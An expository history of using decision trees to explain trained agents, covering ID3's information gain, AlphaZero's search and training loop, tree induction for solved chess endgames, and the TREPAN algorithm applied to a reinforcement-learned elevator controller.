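# Explaining Reinforcement-Learning and Game-Playing Agents with Decision Trees

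## Decision trees, trained agents and planners

A decision tree is a model that applies a sequence of simple tests to an input to reach an answer. Each internal node is a test, the branches below it are the test's possible results, and each leaf is an answer. Anyone can follow an input from the first test to a leaf and list the facts that decided the answer. A neural network has no such path because it calculates its answer from thousands or millions of learned numbers, and a reader can learn little from any one of them alone.

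Since the 1990s, researchers have trained decision trees to imitate neural networks so that people could read the tree in place of the network. Early methods mostly imitated classifiers, which take one input and return one label. An agent is a program that chooses a series of actions, and its earlier actions affect the situations it faces later. Some agents also plan, examining many possible futures before each action. Training a tree to imitate an agent therefore requires some ideas from reinforcement learning and game search as well as from tree learning.

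### Growing a decision tree

Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, illustrated the tree learner ID3 with a toy problem that textbooks still use. The data describe 14 Saturday mornings by four attributes (outlook, temperature, humidity and wind). Nine mornings are labelled suitable for some activity and five unsuitable. ID3 has to decide which attribute to test first.

ID3 makes that choice by measuring uncertainty. For a group with p examples of one class and n of the other, the entropy is

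I(p, n) = −(p/(p+n)) log₂(p/(p+n)) − (n/(p+n)) log₂(n/(p+n)).

Entropy is 0 bits when all the examples share a label and 1 bit when the two labels are equally common. For nine against five it is 0.940 bits. Now split the mornings by outlook. The five sunny mornings divide two to three, with an entropy of 0.971. All four overcast mornings are suitable, so their entropy is 0. The five rainy mornings divide three to two, which gives 0.971 again. Weighting each group by its size gives

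(5/14 × 0.971) + (4/14 × 0) + (5/14 × 0.971) = 0.694 bits.

The test on outlook removes 0.940 − 0.694 = 0.246 bits of uncertainty, a reduction called the information gain. Humidity would gain 0.151 bits, wind 0.048 and temperature 0.029, so ID3 puts outlook at the top and then repeats the procedure inside each group. Among the sunny mornings, the three humid ones are unsuitable and the other two are suitable. Among the rainy ones, wind fully separates the suitable mornings from the unsuitable ones. The finished tree has three tests and five leaves, and it does not use temperature.

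The procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the best split available at the time and never revisits it. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the guide to tree learning in a widely used Python library, notes that finding an optimal tree is NP-complete, so practical programs make a locally good choice at each node instead. A greedy learner can miss useful splits when two facts matter only in combination. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on. Testing either switch alone gains nothing, so the learner has no basis for choosing it, although testing both in turn would settle every case.

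Many later programs, including the one in scikit-learn, follow the CART method of 1984. CART splits every node in two, using a threshold for numerical features ("petal width at most 0.8 cm"). It often uses the Gini index instead of entropy. The Gini index is the sum of pₖ(1 − pₖ) over the classes, where pₖ is the share of the node's examples that belong to class k. The two measures usually give similar results.

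A regression tree predicts a number instead of a class. Each leaf gives the average of the training examples that reach it, and the learner picks the feature and threshold that leave the smallest total squared error:

Σ (y − ȳ_left)² + Σ (y − ȳ_right)²,

where the first sum runs over the examples that go left and the second over those that go right. In James (2023), in *Tree-Based Methods*, the example is the salaries of baseball players, fitted on a logarithmic scale. The first test is whether a player has spent fewer than 4.5 years in the major leagues. If so, the tree predicts about 165,000 dollars. For longer careers a second test asks about hits in the previous season, and the predictions are about 403,000 dollars below 117.5 hits and 845,000 above. Regression trees matter for agents because, as the next pages explain, a trained agent often attaches a number to each action, and a tree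 can learn those numbers too.

Left alone, a tree learner keeps splitting until it has fitted the accidents of its data. Quinlan changed one label in the 14 mornings, and the smallest tree that fitted them all grew from 8 nodes to 12. His remedy was a statistical test that blocks a split unless the attribute is almost certainly relevant. Another remedy is a depth limit. A tree of depth 3 with two-way tests has at most 8 leaves, and one of depth 10 has up to 1,024. A third is pruning: grow a large tree first, then cut it back to the subtree with the lowest value of

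(training error) + α × (number of leaves),

where a larger α means a smaller tree. Pruning has an advantage over stopping early, since a split that looks useless may have a very good one just below it, as with the two switches. James describes a 12-leaf salary tree for which the best size, tested on held-out data, was only three leaves.

When a tree is meant to explain something, its size matters for readability as much as for overfitting. A person can take in eight leaves at a glance but won't read a thousand. Trees can also be unstable. According to the scikit-learn guide, small changes in the data can produce a completely different tree. This is more of a problem for explanation than for prediction, because two trees may predict equally well but yield different explanations.

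### Reading a model or questioning it

There are two broad ways to extract rules from a trained neural network. "Decompositional" methods turn the network's units and connections into rules piece by piece. "Pedagogical" methods treat the network as a black box and fit rules to its recorded inputs and outputs. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) also lists "eclectic" methods, which mix the two. Nearly all the trees in the history that follows come from pedagogical methods.

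A tree learner with a fixed dataset runs short of examples near the bottom of the tree, where few cases reach each node. A learner that can query a trained model can get as many examples as it needs, because the model will label any combination of features, including ones that never occurred in its training data. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik based their TREPAN algorithm on this kind of querying in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*.

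The trained model in this arrangement is the teacher, and the tree that copies it is a surrogate tree. The surrogate learns from the teacher's answers in place of the true labels. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) gives the reason: training on the teacher's labels can substantially improve the match between the two models. The standard measure of that match is fidelity,

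fidelity = (test cases where tree and teacher give the same answer) / (all test cases).

Fidelity measures how often the tree agrees with its teacher, while accuracy measures how often the tree is right. If a teacher is right on 90 of 100 cases, a tree that matches it on all 100 has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 90%. A tree that corrects the teacher's ten mistakes and matches it elsewhere has a fidelity of 90% and an accuracy of 100%. The better choice depends on the tree's purpose, and *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* takes up an older distinction on this point. Someone who plans to replace the network with the tree should judge the tree by accuracy, while someone who wants to know what the network does needs fidelity.

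A decision tree can match an agent's every choice without reaching those choices in the same way. Similarly, two pupils can give the same answers to every multiplication up to ten times ten, one from memory and the other by repeated addition, and nobody could tell from the answers which pupil used which method. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes external fidelity, which is agreement in predictions, from faithfulness to the original decision process, which agreement doesn't guarantee. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) argues that extracted rules approximate what a network does and provide only a guess at why.

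Examining an agent's internal activity does not necessarily show why it chose a move. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied a chess program's network, in which each of the 20 main layers outputs 16,384 numbers. They trained simple linear models to predict human chess concepts from those numbers, such as whether the player to move still has both bishops. Many concepts could be predicted, so the layers' outputs contain information about them. But the researchers warn that their method finds correlations and cannot establish that the network relies on a concept when it picks a move.

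### What changes when the model is an agent

Reinforcement learning trains agents by reward and usually models the task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward r. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Sometimes the designer has to include history in the state to make this true. For example, the rules of Go forbid repeating a position, so which moves are legal depends on earlier positions as well as the current one, and Go programs take recent positions as part of their input.

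A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. The return from time t is the sum of the rewards still to come,

G(t) = r(t+1) + γ r(t+2) + γ² r(t+3) + …,

where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 the return is the plain total over the episode. In a board game the only reward arrives at the end, commonly +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, so the return is simply the result.

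Two averages of the return do most of the work. The value of a state is the expected return for an agent that starts there and follows π:

V^π(s) = E[ G(t) | the state at t is s ].

The Q-value fixes the first action as well and lets π choose afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ G(t) | the state at t is s and the action is a ].

A state's value is the average of its Q-values, weighted by the policy's action probabilities, V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q^π(s, a). A Q-value is the expected sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state, Q^π(s, a) = E[ r + γ V^π(s′) ]. In a two-player game, the opponent's reply comes between s and s′, so a Q-value always depends on the assumed opponent.

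Fidelity is a flawed measure for agents because it counts every disagreement between a tree and its teacher equally, while Q-values show that some matter far more than others. If the best move in a chess position has a Q-value of 0.50 and the second best 0.49, a tree that picks the second loses almost nothing. In another position, the values might be 0.90 and −0.80 because every move but one loses the queen. A single wrong choice in such a critical state can lose the game. A tree that matches its teacher in 95% of positions may therefore play nearly as well as the teacher or lose every game, depending on which positions make up the other 5%.

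A tree's measured fidelity also depends on which states it is tested on. In Quinlan's example, the tree classifies Saturday mornings by their weather, and its predictions don't affect later mornings. An agent's actions, however, determine which states it meets next. If a tree learns from a strong player's games, its training data contains the positions that strong players reach. When the tree plays for itself, one odd move may lead to a position unlike any in that data, where a further mistake is more likely. Its fidelity can therefore be much lower on the positions it reaches itself than on the teacher's. McGrath and colleagues dealt with a related problem by testing every version of their network on one fixed collection of human games, since different policies would otherwise have produced different mixes of positions.

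Listing every state is not a practical solution either. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, gives a figure of around 10⁴⁷ states for chess, so any chess policy, whether a network or a tree, has to generalise from a tiny sample.

### How AlphaZero plans and learns

The agents so far could have been simple reflexes that map each state to an action, but DeepMind's AlphaZero is a different kind of agent. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go but no human games, and trained a separate copy for each game. The chess version played 100 games against Stockfish, the previous year's champion chess program, and lost none.

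AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position s and returns (p, v) = f(s). The vector p is the prior, which gives a probability for every move before any search. The number v estimates the result of the game, from −1 to +1. For chess, the network's input and output are much larger than four attributes and two classes. The input is a stack of 119 boards of 8 × 8 numbers, 7,616 in all, and the output covers 4,672 conceivable moves, with the probabilities of illegal moves set to zero.

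The search is Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS. It runs many simulations from the current position to build a branching record of future positions. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the full procedure for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from which AlphaZero descends. For every move a in every recorded position s, the search stores the prior P(s, a), the number of times it has tried the move, N(s, a), and the average evaluation of the positions it reached that way, Q(s, a). This Q is a running estimate and may differ considerably from the true Q-value.

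Each simulation begins at the current position and walks down the record. At every step it takes the move with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where

U(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √(total visits to s's moves) / (1 + N(s, a)),

and the constant c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c = 1 and the moves from a position have had 100 visits between them. Move A has a prior of 0.6, an average of 0.10 and 80 visits, so its score is 0.10 + 0.6 × 10/81, about 0.17. Move B has a prior of only 0.1 and an average of 0.05, but the search has tried it just 4 times, and its score is 0.05 + 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.25. The next simulation goes to B. If B turns out badly, its average drops and its count rises, and the search soon returns to A. If B turns out well, it attracts more visits.

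The walk ends at a position that is not yet in the record. The network evaluates the position once, producing a value v and priors for its moves, and the search adds the position to the record. The search then goes back up the path, adding one to each visit count and using v to update each average. Older forms of MCTS played random moves from the new position to the end of the game and used that result where AlphaZero uses v. Piastra's *Monte Carlo Tree Search* explains these older forms step by step.

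In training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations per move. It then turns the visit counts at the current position into probabilities,

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/τ).

With the temperature τ at 1, a move that took 600 of 800 visits gets a probability of 0.75. As τ approaches 0, the probability of the most visited move approaches 1. Visit counts are steadier than averages for this purpose, because two lucky visits can give a move a high average but add only two to its count.

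The learning loop follows from this. The program plays both sides of a game, choosing each move from the search probabilities, with some random noise in the priors so that unlikely moves get a trial. For each position it stores the search probabilities π and, once the game is over, the result z. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a) + c′‖θ‖².

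The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result, and the last keeps the weights small. The middle term is the cross-entropy between the search and the prior. If the search gave 75% of its visits to one move and 25% to another, a 50–50 prior gives a cross-entropy of 0.693 (in natural logarithms), and a 75–25 prior gives 0.562, the lowest possible. So the network learns to produce immediately what the search took 800 simulations to find. The improved network then guides the next searches, which find better moves, and these become the next targets. The chess version trained on 44 million games in nine hours, using thousands of specialised chips.

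As in tree extraction, AlphaZero has a teacher, which is the search, and a copy, which is the network's prior. The prior is trained to match the search by minimising cross-entropy, and growing a classification tree by entropy amounts to minimising the same kind of loss. Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero's network in a Go tournament without any search, so that it simply played the move with the highest prior, which gives a measure of how good the copy was. It reached an Elo rating of 3,055, while the full program, at five seconds a move, reached 5,185. The gap is more than 2,100 points, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

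The comparison is slightly unfair to the network, because the search uses the network and so improves whenever the network does. Still, this was a very large network, trained on 29 million games specifically to match the search, and most of the playing strength beyond that of a good Go program still depended on the search. It would be surprising if a decision tree small enough to read matched the search better.

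Anyone who wants to copy an agent like AlphaZero has to decide whether the teacher is the network's prior or the search's visit counts. The prior is a fixed function of the position, computed in one pass through the network. The visit counts include the results of looking ahead, so they change with the number of simulations. McGrath and colleagues studied the network without the search because they were interested in what they called the "intuitive" side of AlphaZero's play.

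### Decision trees and search trees

MCTS builds a search tree, and papers on this subject use "tree" for both this and a decision tree, sometimes in the same paragraph. In a decision tree, each node is a test on the current position ("is the king in check?"), each branch is a possible answer, and each leaf holds the tree's output. In a search tree, each node is a position that might arise later, each branch is a move, and each leaf marks the edge of what the search has examined so far.

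Decision trees and search trees also differ in how long they last. A learner grows a decision tree once and then uses the same tree for every position. AlphaGo Zero grows its search tree during the game, keeps the part below the move it plays and discards the rest. A printed search tree would be a true record of what the program searched, but it would contain hundreds of positions for a single move and give no general rule for the next one.

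A surrogate tree gives a general rule for an agent's moves but leaves out the future positions a planner considered. For example, a planner may give up a rook because it has found a forced win several moves later. The surrogate receives only the current position and the move, not the later positions that justify the sacrifice. It may still predict the sacrifice if its tests happen to pick out the positions where such sacrifices work. Its fidelity will then be high, but it will explain the move by a pattern on the current board. It is unclear how much people can learn about a planning agent from a tree that only maps positions to moves.

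## Decision trees learned from solved chess endgames, 1979 to 1987

About fifteen years before TREPAN, researchers were using decision trees in place of search in chess endgames, where so few pieces remain that a computer can calculate the true result of every position. They could then train a tree to predict those results from features of the position alone.

The work began as an exercise in a graduate course that Donald Michie, who ran a machine intelligence laboratory in Edinburgh, taught at Stanford in 1978. Michie gave the class a problem that he thought too complex to program by conventional means. Ross Quinlan, a visiting professor from Sydney, decided to try it too, as Michie (1985) recalled in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*. Quinlan had once assisted the psychologist Earl Hunt, who had published a tree-learning algorithm in the 1960s. By the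 end of term, Quinlan had solved the problem with a program that extended Hunt's algorithm. This program became ID3.

Given a position with king and rook against king and knight, the program had to decide whether the knight's side was lost within a fixed number of ply, where a ply is one move by one player. Search can answer this directly. For two ply, with the knight's side to move, a program tries every move and every reply, and the position is lost if each move allows a reply that gives mate or wins the knight. For three ply, the rook's side moves first and needs one move that produces such a position. Michie's challenge was to decide without search, using only patterns visible on the board. Gaines (1995) reproduced an example, an ID3 tree for a rook-versus-knight problem. The tree tests whether certain pieces stand in a line, whether the rook attacks the king, and how many squares separate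 one piece from another.

ID3 still needed correct answers to learn from, and these came from exhaustive calculation. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had already computed a table covering all four million positions of king and queen against king and rook, which Michie (1985) describes in *Human Window on the World*. *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (Shapiro, 1983), a doctoral thesis from Michie's laboratory, sets out the standard method, which works backwards. The program marks every position that is already decided, then steps back to the positions that lead there, and repeats. If the winning side is to move, the position is marked as won when at least one move leads to a won position. If the losing side is to move, every move has to lead to one. Because this calculation had already labelled the positions, ID3 only had to find a combination of visible features that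 separated the lost positions from the rest.

### From 1.4 million positions to 715 descriptions

In the three-ply task, Quinlan described 1.4 million positions with 49 yes-or-no attributes. This produced only 715 distinct descriptions, each covering about 2,000 positions on average. A tree that classified all 715 correctly had about 150 nodes.

This compression works only if no description covers both lost and safe positions. Shapiro calls it a clash when a lost position and a safe one share a description. No tree can resolve a clash, because every available test gives the same result for both positions, so people had to correct a faulty attribute or invent a new one. Michie knew of no source for the attributes other than a specialist in the subject, and programs that discover board features themselves came much later.

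ID3 grew a tree from a small random sample of the examples, which Quinlan called the window, and tested the tree on the rest. If the tree misclassified any, ID3 added some of them to the window and grew a new tree. With training sets of up to 30,000 examples, a few rounds were enough to reach a correct tree.

Quinlan also grew trees from a random 20% of the 715 descriptions and tested them on the rest. They classified just over 84% correctly, while always guessing the more common class would have scored about 65%. A second version of the task, with 39 attributes and 551 distinct descriptions, gave almost the same accuracy. The trees had clearly captured real regularities, but they made far too many mistakes to replace a search unless ID3 had access to the whole space, as it does in a solved endgame. For an agent whose states nobody can list, the 84% figure is probably the better guide to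 how accurate a tree will be.

The complete trees ran quickly. Shapiro credits Quinlan's induced programs with five times the running efficiency of the best ones written by hand.

### The human window

In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, Michie (1982) compared the memory and computation needed for three ways to answer the rook-versus-knight question. One program calculated the answer from the moves, another looked up the position's features in a table of 428 distinct combinations, and the third ran a tree that ID3 had induced. Calculation needs little memory but a lot of computation for each position. A table of features replaces most of that computation with storage, but the program must still evaluate every feature to find the right entry. A tree program evaluates only the features on one path.

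Michie considered human limits as well as machine time. A person cannot memorise a giant table or carry out a large search mentally. He used the term "human window" for the range between these extremes, where a program demands no more memory or calculation than a human brain can manage. Shapiro used a similar criterion, "brain-compatible", for a rule that a person can both understand and apply mentally to any given case.

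Shapiro measured the computing resources used for a simpler endgame, king and pawn against king, after subtracting the program's other overheads. He tested a look-up table, a set of small linked trees that he called structured, and 128 single large trees that he called unstructured.

| Method | Memory (kilobytes) | Time per position (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up table | 13.1 | 4.5 |
| Structured trees | 6.8 | 19.1 |
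| Unstructured tree, average | 7.0 | 23.9 |
| Unstructured tree, fastest | 6.9 | 13.9 |
| Unstructured tree, slowest | 7.0 | 32.9 |

The look-up table was easily the fastest. It also had the lowest product of memory and time, which Shapiro calculated to be less than half that of the structured trees. The better reason to prefer a tree in this endgame was therefore readability rather than efficiency, since the table held one bit per position and contained nothing a person could read.

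### Splitting an endgame into small trees

These decision trees were not always readable, however. Quinlan conceded that experts often found little that was familiar in trees for their own subject. Rob Gordon and Marcel Schoppers, who worked with Shapiro at the University of Illinois, described the rook-versus-knight tree as inscrutable even for experts, because it was too large and disorganised to memorise. Shapiro included their project report in his thesis.

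Shapiro's remedy, developed with Tim Niblett, was structured induction. An expert names the facts that matter most in a problem, and a programmer codes the simple ones directly. The expert breaks the others down into simpler facts until the programmer can code all those at the lowest level. ID3 then builds a separate tree for each subproblem, starting from the lowest level. Each finished tree serves as a single attribute in the tree above it.

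In king and pawn against king, White wins by promoting the pawn, and otherwise the game is drawn. With Black to move, there are 83,622 legal positions after allowing for left-right symmetry. Niblett acted as the expert and split the problem into five subproblems. One is whether the pawn can run to the last rank without another move by White's king. The others deal with pawns on the edge of the board, pawns on particular ranks, and a pattern of key squares for White's king. The top-level tree checks the subproblems in turn, and White wins if the answer to any of them is yes.

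This division missed a few positions that White wins. In these positions, Black can stop the pawn from running or keep White's king from reaching its key squares, but cannot do both with one move. Every subproblem's tree outputs "no", so Shapiro had to add a sixth attribute, "interfere", to catch these cases.

The six resulting trees had between 7 and 20 nodes each, counting tests and answers. They needed about 60 training examples in total, and ID3 grew them in 2.6 seconds. For comparison, Shapiro pooled the attributes from all the subproblems and grew the 128 unstructured trees without Niblett's division. These required 304 examples, and growing one took 140 seconds on average. Both kinds classified every position correctly. Only 36 of the 128 unstructured trees took less computation to run than the structured set.

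A person could also read the structured trees as checklists, because at each test one answer decided the classification and the other led to the next test. Shapiro rated the brain-compatibility of the structured trees as good and that of the unstructured trees as poor. These ratings are weaker evidence than the counts and timings because he was judging a method he had designed.

### Trees built from an expert's examples

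Shapiro's harder case was king and pawn against king and rook, with White to move and the pawn one step from promotion. This endgame has 209,718 legal positions, and none of the chess books he consulted covered it. He had no table of results at first, so he, Gordon and Schoppers supplied the first examples and labels themselves. Danny Kopec, a former Scottish chess champion, then added more to try to make the trees fail.

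Once a table became available, Shapiro could check every stage of the work. After four person-weeks and 101 examples, the trees misclassified 1,918 positions, or 0.9%. Another six person-weeks reduced the errors to 15. Shapiro removed these in under two hours because his program could print each question it had tested, with the answer, which showed where the reasoning had gone wrong. Comparing the trees with the table also revealed an error in the table, which had recorded a stalemate as a win for White.

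The final solution consisted of nine trees with 108 nodes in total, and no tree used more than seven attributes. Shapiro also grew 50 unstructured trees for the same task, which averaged 95.6 nodes and took 15.5% less computation to run. The structured solution was easier to understand because a reader had to consider only a few questions at a time. According to Quinlan, each of the nine trees "made sense" to an expert, whereas the single large tree was totally opaque.

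Much of the knowledge in the solution came from the people who had divided up the problem. The structured trees needed 61 examples, while an unstructured tree needed 175. When Shapiro gave ID3 the same 61 examples without the expert's structure, the resulting trees classified an average of 72% of positions correctly, compared with 62% for always answering "won". He estimated that the structure accounted for 84% of the solution's power to classify positions.

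Even a tree with no errors could give a misleading explanation. The experts had provided an attribute for checkmate, but ID3 left it out because other tests already produced the right answers. In one position where White was checkmated, the trees correctly classified the position as "not won", but the explanation was that White's king was on the promotion square, delaying the pawn. A chess player would simply say that White was checkmated. Shapiro regarded this as a defect and proposed letting experts set constraints, such as requiring the checkmate test to appear in the tree.

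Gaines, writing later, was less optimistic about readability. In *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*, he reconstructed Shapiro's rook endgame using a more compact kind of diagram that allows for exceptions. He argued that people generally find both trees and rules hard to understand on substantial problems.

### Where the search went

In the pawn endgame, a few static tests can replace a search. A simple program would search nine ply ahead and examine up to 30,000 positions to find out whether the pawn can run. Shapiro's tree for this subproblem has only 17 nodes, because the question is largely a race that can be settled by counting. One attribute compares the pawn's distance from the last rank with the Black king's "effective distance", the length of its shortest route that avoids every square the White king attacks. Two other attributes handle special cases, such as stalemate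 at the edge of the board. Without these two, the tree shrinks to 13 nodes and still classifies 99.998% of the relevant positions correctly.

A static tree can therefore replace a search of fixed depth if its attributes already express what the search would find. It can even replace a very deep search, since the longest win in this endgame takes 38 ply. But computing some of the attributes still requires looking ahead. Finding the king's shortest safe route is itself a small search, and an attribute in the rook endgame tests whether Black can "renew the check to good advantage", which depends on future moves. Someone who reads only the tree sees the name of the test but not the calculation behind it.

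Inventing such attributes took a lot of work. For pawns on the edge of the board, Shapiro and Niblett began with four attributes and needed eight rounds of revision to reach a set of ten without clashes. Changing an attribute to remove one clash often created others. The whole pawn endgame took about six person-weeks, at least half of which went on special cases in two subproblems. That was still quicker than conventional programming, which could take several months. Because a table of results was available, Shapiro often altered an attribute just to fix a single misclassified position, and he judged the resulting attributes cumbersome and opaque. He considered the rook endgame's trees easier to understand because their attributes had to follow the experts' own ideas.

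These trees also solve an easier problem than playing the endgame, because they classify a position as won or not won but do not choose a move. A player could apply the tree to the position after each legal move, which is a one-ply search, and pick a move that keeps the win. The player might still shuffle between won positions forever, because the tree does not show how many moves away the win is. Shapiro notes that a tree trained only on won and not won cannot in general replace a table that also records the number of moves to the win.

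## The TREPAN method and its test on an elevator controller, 1994 to 1996

TREPAN, an algorithm by Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, builds a decision tree using labels from a trained neural network. Some of those labels will be wrong, but few problems have a table of correct answers like the solved positions from which ID3 learned chess endgames. Craven also tested TREPAN on a network trained by reinforcement learning to control a group of elevators.

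### The network as a source of labels

Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, treated rule extraction as a learning problem. Their program collected labelled examples from the network and generalised from them. Many earlier methods had instead searched for rules, generating candidates and checking each one against the network, but the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

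That program still produced if-then rules, and its queries were about whole regions of the input space, for example whether all inputs with a certain feature get the same label. Such queries are hard to answer for a network with hidden layers. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) describes the two changes that led to TREPAN, which queries the network about one input at a time and grows a tree instead of rules. A tree labels every possible input, so TREPAN never has to look for regions it has missed.

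TREPAN (the name also stands for "trees parroting networks") needs only a teacher that takes a list of feature values and produces output that can be sorted into classes. Craven calls this teacher the oracle. TREPAN first has the network relabel the training examples.

### Made-up examples for the lower nodes

Nodes near the bottom of a tree can have very little data. One of Craven's datasets describes only 303 heart patients. After five even splits, fewer than ten of them would reach each node, which is too few to choose a test reliably.

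TREPAN sets a minimum number of cases for every decision, which was 10,000 in the thesis. If only m training examples reach a node, the algorithm generates another 10,000 − m inputs and has the network label them. It therefore uses as many cases to choose a test near the bottom of the tree as it does at the top.

These made-up inputs, or query instances, should resemble real ones, because otherwise TREPAN would use its few nodes on combinations that hardly ever occur. It estimates from the training data how often each feature takes each value. For a categorical feature, it uses the frequency of each category. For a numerical feature, it places a small bell curve on every observed value and averages the curves. Further down the tree, it makes new estimates from the examples that reach a node if a statistical test shows that they differ from the examples higher up. Each made-up input must also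 satisfy all the tests on the path to its node. On the branch where x > 0.4, for example, TREPAN draws x only from values above 0.4.

The weakness of this procedure is that it draws each feature separately. Craven measured the effect of the query instances by removing them from TREPAN in six classification tasks. Fidelity clearly fell in three tasks and barely changed in two. In the sixth, the diagnosis of faults on telephone lines, it rose from 89.3% to over 95%. The features in that task depend strongly on one another, so the query instances were misleading.

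This is a concern for agents too, since the features of a game position usually constrain each other. A program that filled each square of a chessboard independently would produce boards with several white kings. Craven noted that researchers can avoid this problem with agents, because a robot can save its sensor readings and a simulator can generate as many realistic states as needed.

### Tests that count conditions

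Most tree learners test one feature at each node. TREPAN can use m-of-n tests, which list n conditions and succeed when at least m of them hold. The test 2-of-{a, not b, c} succeeds if a is true and b is false, if a and c are both true, or if b is false and c is true. A tree limited to single-feature tests needs five nodes to express this test.

To build an m-of-n test, TREPAN starts from the single condition with the highest information gain. It then tries adding conditions, either keeping m the same or raising it by one. For example, it can move from 2-of-{a, b} to 2-of-{a, b, c} or 3-of-{a, b, c}. It keeps the two best candidates at each step and rejects any addition that does not significantly change how the test divides the cases. A feature may appear in only one m-of-n test on any path, because otherwise generating an input that satisfies every test on the path could require solving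 a hard logic problem.

A tree with few nodes can still be hard to read if its tests are long. One of Craven's trees for recognising protein-coding DNA has only two internal nodes, but one of them tests whether at least 14 of 28 conditions hold. Craven therefore counted feature references as well as nodes, and an m-of-n test counted as n references.

### Deciding where to grow and when to stop

Because TREPAN works with a limited number of nodes, it has to use them where they help most. It expands the node N with the highest value of

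f(N) = reach(N) × (1 − fidelity(N)),

where reach(N) is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the node and fidelity(N) is the share of those on which the tree currently agrees with the network. Suppose half of all cases reach node A, where agreement is 95%, and a tenth reach node B, where agreement is 60%. The scores are 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 for A and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for B, so TREPAN expands B. In Craven's six classification tasks this best-first order gave about the same fidelity as growing the tree one level at a time. Its practical advantage is that a user can stop at any number of nodes.

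A node becomes a leaf when TREPAN is confident that nearly all the inputs reaching it get the same label. If every case so far has the same label, the number of cases required is

z²(1 − ε)/ε,

where ε is the share of exceptions to tolerate and z depends on the confidence level. For 95% confidence that exceptions make up no more than 5%, z is about 1.645 and the formula gives 52 cases. Growth also ends at a maximum size, 31 internal nodes in the thesis. TREPAN then goes back through the sequence of trees it has grown and returns the one with the highest fidelity on data held back for this purpose.

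### Results on two classifiers

Craven compared TREPAN with C4.5, Quinlan's successor to ID3. C4.5 learned from the true labels without using a network. The table gives average results for two of the tasks.

| Measure | Heart disease | Protein-coding DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the network | 84.5% | 94.1% |
| Accuracy of the C4.5 tree | 74.6% | 90.4% |
| Accuracy of the TREPAN tree | 83.2% | 93.1% |
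| Fidelity of the TREPAN tree | 96.0% | 94.1% |
| Internal nodes, C4.5 | 15.5 | 153.3 |
| Internal nodes, TREPAN | 10.7 | 9.0 |
| Feature references, C4.5 | 15.5 | 153.3 |
| Feature references, TREPAN | 24.4 | 70.5 |

In both tasks, the tree extracted from the network was more accurate than the tree learned from the actual labels. The gain in readability was less consistent. The DNA tree had far fewer nodes and feature references than C4.5's, while the heart tree had fewer nodes but more feature references.

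### The elevator network

Craven tested TREPAN on an elevator-control network that Crites and Barto had developed without planning to extract a tree from it. In *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*, they simulated a 10-storey building with four elevator cars during an afternoon rush hour, when most passengers want to go down to the lobby. The states of the buttons and the approximate positions of the cars can combine in more than 10²² ways.

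A separate agent controls each car, and fixed rules determine most of the car's behaviour. For instance, a car cannot pass a floor where one of its passengers wants to get off, or stop where nobody wants to get on or off. The agent's only real choice is whether a moving car should stop at the floor it is approaching or continue past it.

The network has 47 inputs, including how long each call button has been lit, the car's position and direction, and how close the other cars are to each floor. Its two outputs are estimated Q-values for "stop" and "continue". Crites and Barto trained it by Q-learning, which adjusts the estimate for each chosen action towards the penalty that builds up before the car's next decision, plus the discounted estimate for the best action at that point. The penalty is the sum of the squared waiting times of everyone waiting, so one very long wait counts for more than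 several short ones.

Training took 60,000 simulated hours, with only downward traffic. Passengers then waited an average of 14.7 seconds when the four agents had separate networks and 14.8 when they shared one. The average wait was 15.1 seconds with the best conventional controller and 21.4 with a method similar to those used in many real buildings. The learned controllers also had the shortest average waits when Crites and Barto added upward traffic and when they doubled it.

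### A tree with four tests

Craven ran the network for 30 simulated hours with downward traffic and saved 16,623 state-action pairs. These pairs were TREPAN's training data, except for a tenth held back to choose the tree's size. The test states came from three more 30-hour runs, one for each traffic pattern.

The resulting tree has 4 internal nodes and 14 feature references. The car continues if it is going up towards any floor from the second to the seventh, if it is at the highest floor where someone is waiting, or if another car is at or near the tenth floor. Otherwise the tree checks four conditions about the buttons and the other cars on the second and ninth floors. If none of them holds, the car continues. If any does, the car stops unless it is going up towards the eighth or ninth floor.

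Anyone can follow these rules, but the tree doesn't show the reasons for them. For example, a car continues when it has reached the highest floor with a waiting passenger, though that would seem a good place to stop. Craven does not discuss the individual tests.

The tree chose the same action as the network in 89.4% of the test states with downward traffic only, 90.8% with some upward traffic, and 91.9% with twice as much upward traffic. Agreement therefore did not depend on the traffic pattern that had supplied the training data. Craven does not report how often the network chose "continue", the answer at four of the tree's five leaves. A rule that always answered "continue" would agree with the network exactly that often. Without this baseline, it is hard to judge how good the agreement figures are and impossible to tell how much the tree's four tests add.

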